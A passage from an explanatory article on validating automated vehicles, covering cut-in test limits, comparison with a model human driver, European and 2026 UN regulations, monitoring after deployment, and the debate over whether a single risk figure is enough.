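where ε is a chosen rate per hour. Cut-ins occurred 4.71 times an hour, so for ε = 0.1 per hour, the range must contain 97.9% of them. One such range starts at a gap of 3.1 m and includes cars that cut in at 70% or more of the automated vehicle's speed. For ε = 0.01, the limits widen to 0.9 m and 10%. A second method, which fits a curve only to the most extreme tenth of the data and looks at speed alone, puts the speed limits at 81% and 42%. The two methods are not strictly comparable, because the first also has to allow for unusual gaps.

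With ε = 0.01, a fleet that drives 30,000 hours a day would meet about 300 cut-ins a day that fall outside the foreseeable range. De Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that large-scale deployment may need a much lower ε.

A collision is *preventable* if a skilled and attentive driver would avoid it. Their model driver takes 0.92 s to react on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28 s, and brakes at up to 6 m/s². One test compares collision probabilities over a whole scenario category. The cruise control from their earlier risk estimate can serve as an example:

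| Scenario category | Collisions, cruise control | Collisions, model driver |
|---|---|---|
| Leading vehicle slows down | 0.73% | 0.08% |
| Cut-in | 0.19% | 0.21% |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 0.92% | 0.0003% |

The cruise control is about as good as the driver at cut-ins, where the small difference could be chance, and far worse in the other two categories. But a system with a better average than the driver could still crash in situations that a person would handle easily. The alternative is to test each concrete scenario separately. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulate the driver in each scenario with random reaction times, stopping when they are 99% sure whether the driver would collide more than half the time, or after 100 runs. A system would then have to avoid a collision in every scenario where the driver usually avoids one. They warn that this stricter test could delay vehicles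 that would already make traffic safer overall.

European rules set a limit for cut-ins without reference to a human driver. They assume that the automated vehicle starts to brake within 0.1 s and needs another 0.3 s to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 10.8 m, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

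Applied to the invented cut-in, with the measured exposure of 4.71 per hour, these tests disagree:

| Test | Requirement | Example vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Category average, compared with the model driver | Collisions in at most about 10% of cut-ins | Passes, with 1.0% |
| Each foreseeable scenario, compared with the model driver | No collisions at gaps above 17.1 m | Passes, since it needs 13.3 m |
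| European cut-in rule | No collisions at gaps above 10.8 m | Fails |
| Indicative fatality limit | At most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Fails by a factor of about 50, even if only one collision in 10,000 is fatal |

About three quarters of the vehicle's collisions happen at gaps between 10.8 m and 13.3 m. These collisions count as acceptable when the vehicle is compared with a human driver, because people react slowly, but a machine should not need that allowance. The law permits almost no collisions at low speed. Since the March 2026 amendment, vehicles that park themselves must avoid any collision with anything in their path in the direction of travel, at no more than 30 km/h.

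### The UN regulations and monitoring in service

The UN forum adopted two regulations on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, is a model for national rules and also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to its summary in *ADS* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, the global regulation covers an audited safety management system and monitoring after deployment, as well as the tests and the safety case. A second UNECE paper titled *ADS* (2026), a late proposal to amend the draft, added a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

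It is still unclear how strictly authorities will interpret these requirements. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt guidance on both texts in March 2027.

Monitoring can test the premises about categories, frequencies and updates against real traffic. European rules, for example, require manufacturers to report serious accidents without delay and driving outside the ODD within a month. Every year, manufacturers must report other events, including communication problems and user mistakes, as totals per hour or kilometre. They must also show that the system's performance is consistent with the pre-release assessment. The reporting list has a separate entry for newly discovered types of safety-relevant scenario.

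Monitoring can measure the rates of common events quickly, but rare events take much longer. A fleet that drives 30,000 hours a day could measure its cut-in rate within hours. To show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would need to drive 30 million hours without a death, which would take about 1,000 days. If the software were updated in that time, the earlier hours might no longer count. Monitoring also finds some failures only after they have hurt someone, so it cannot replace evidence gathered before release.

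### Whether a number is enough

Op den Camp and de Gelder argue for a risk figure with a confidence interval. Authorities need a result that is unambiguous to experts and can be explained to politicians and the public, and most people understand the idea of risk. The figure can also be compared with that of human drivers, and it shows which scenario category needs work.

Burton and Herd say that a safety argument for machine learning has to combine numbers with qualitative reasoning. Testers can measure how often small disturbances in an image mislead a pedestrian detector, but a failure rate measured on the developers' own test images does not show whether they have correctly described what a pedestrian can look like. Some of Burton and Herd's remedies change the design, for example by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, so that the definition of a pedestrian matters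 less. They note that researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument, but that these need reliable confidence values for its parts, and those values often come from expert judgement.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since Op den Camp and de Gelder also ask for convincing argument and validated tools. They still differ on how much a figure means when its premises rest on judgement. Suppose a manufacturer is 95% confident that its vehicle meets the limit if the premises about categories, frequencies, simulation and updates all hold, and 95% confident in each of those four premises. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four hold is 81%, and the evidence supports the claim with about 77% confidence. Nobody measured the 95% for each premise, so the 77% is only as reliable as the judgements used to calculate it. It is still a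 better guide than the original 95%, which ignores doubt about the premises. The safest course is to publish the lower figure with the premises and the evidence for each, so that a regulator can reject one premise without redoing the whole calculation.

Burton and Herd say a convincing safety argument may be possible for a well-understood system in an unpredictable environment, or for an opaque neural network with a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, task and system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. They recommend restricting where and how the system operates, and lifting the restrictions step by step as evidence from operation accumulates. If that evidence contradicts an assumption, the manufacturer has to tighten the restrictions again or withdraw the system until it can make a new argument.
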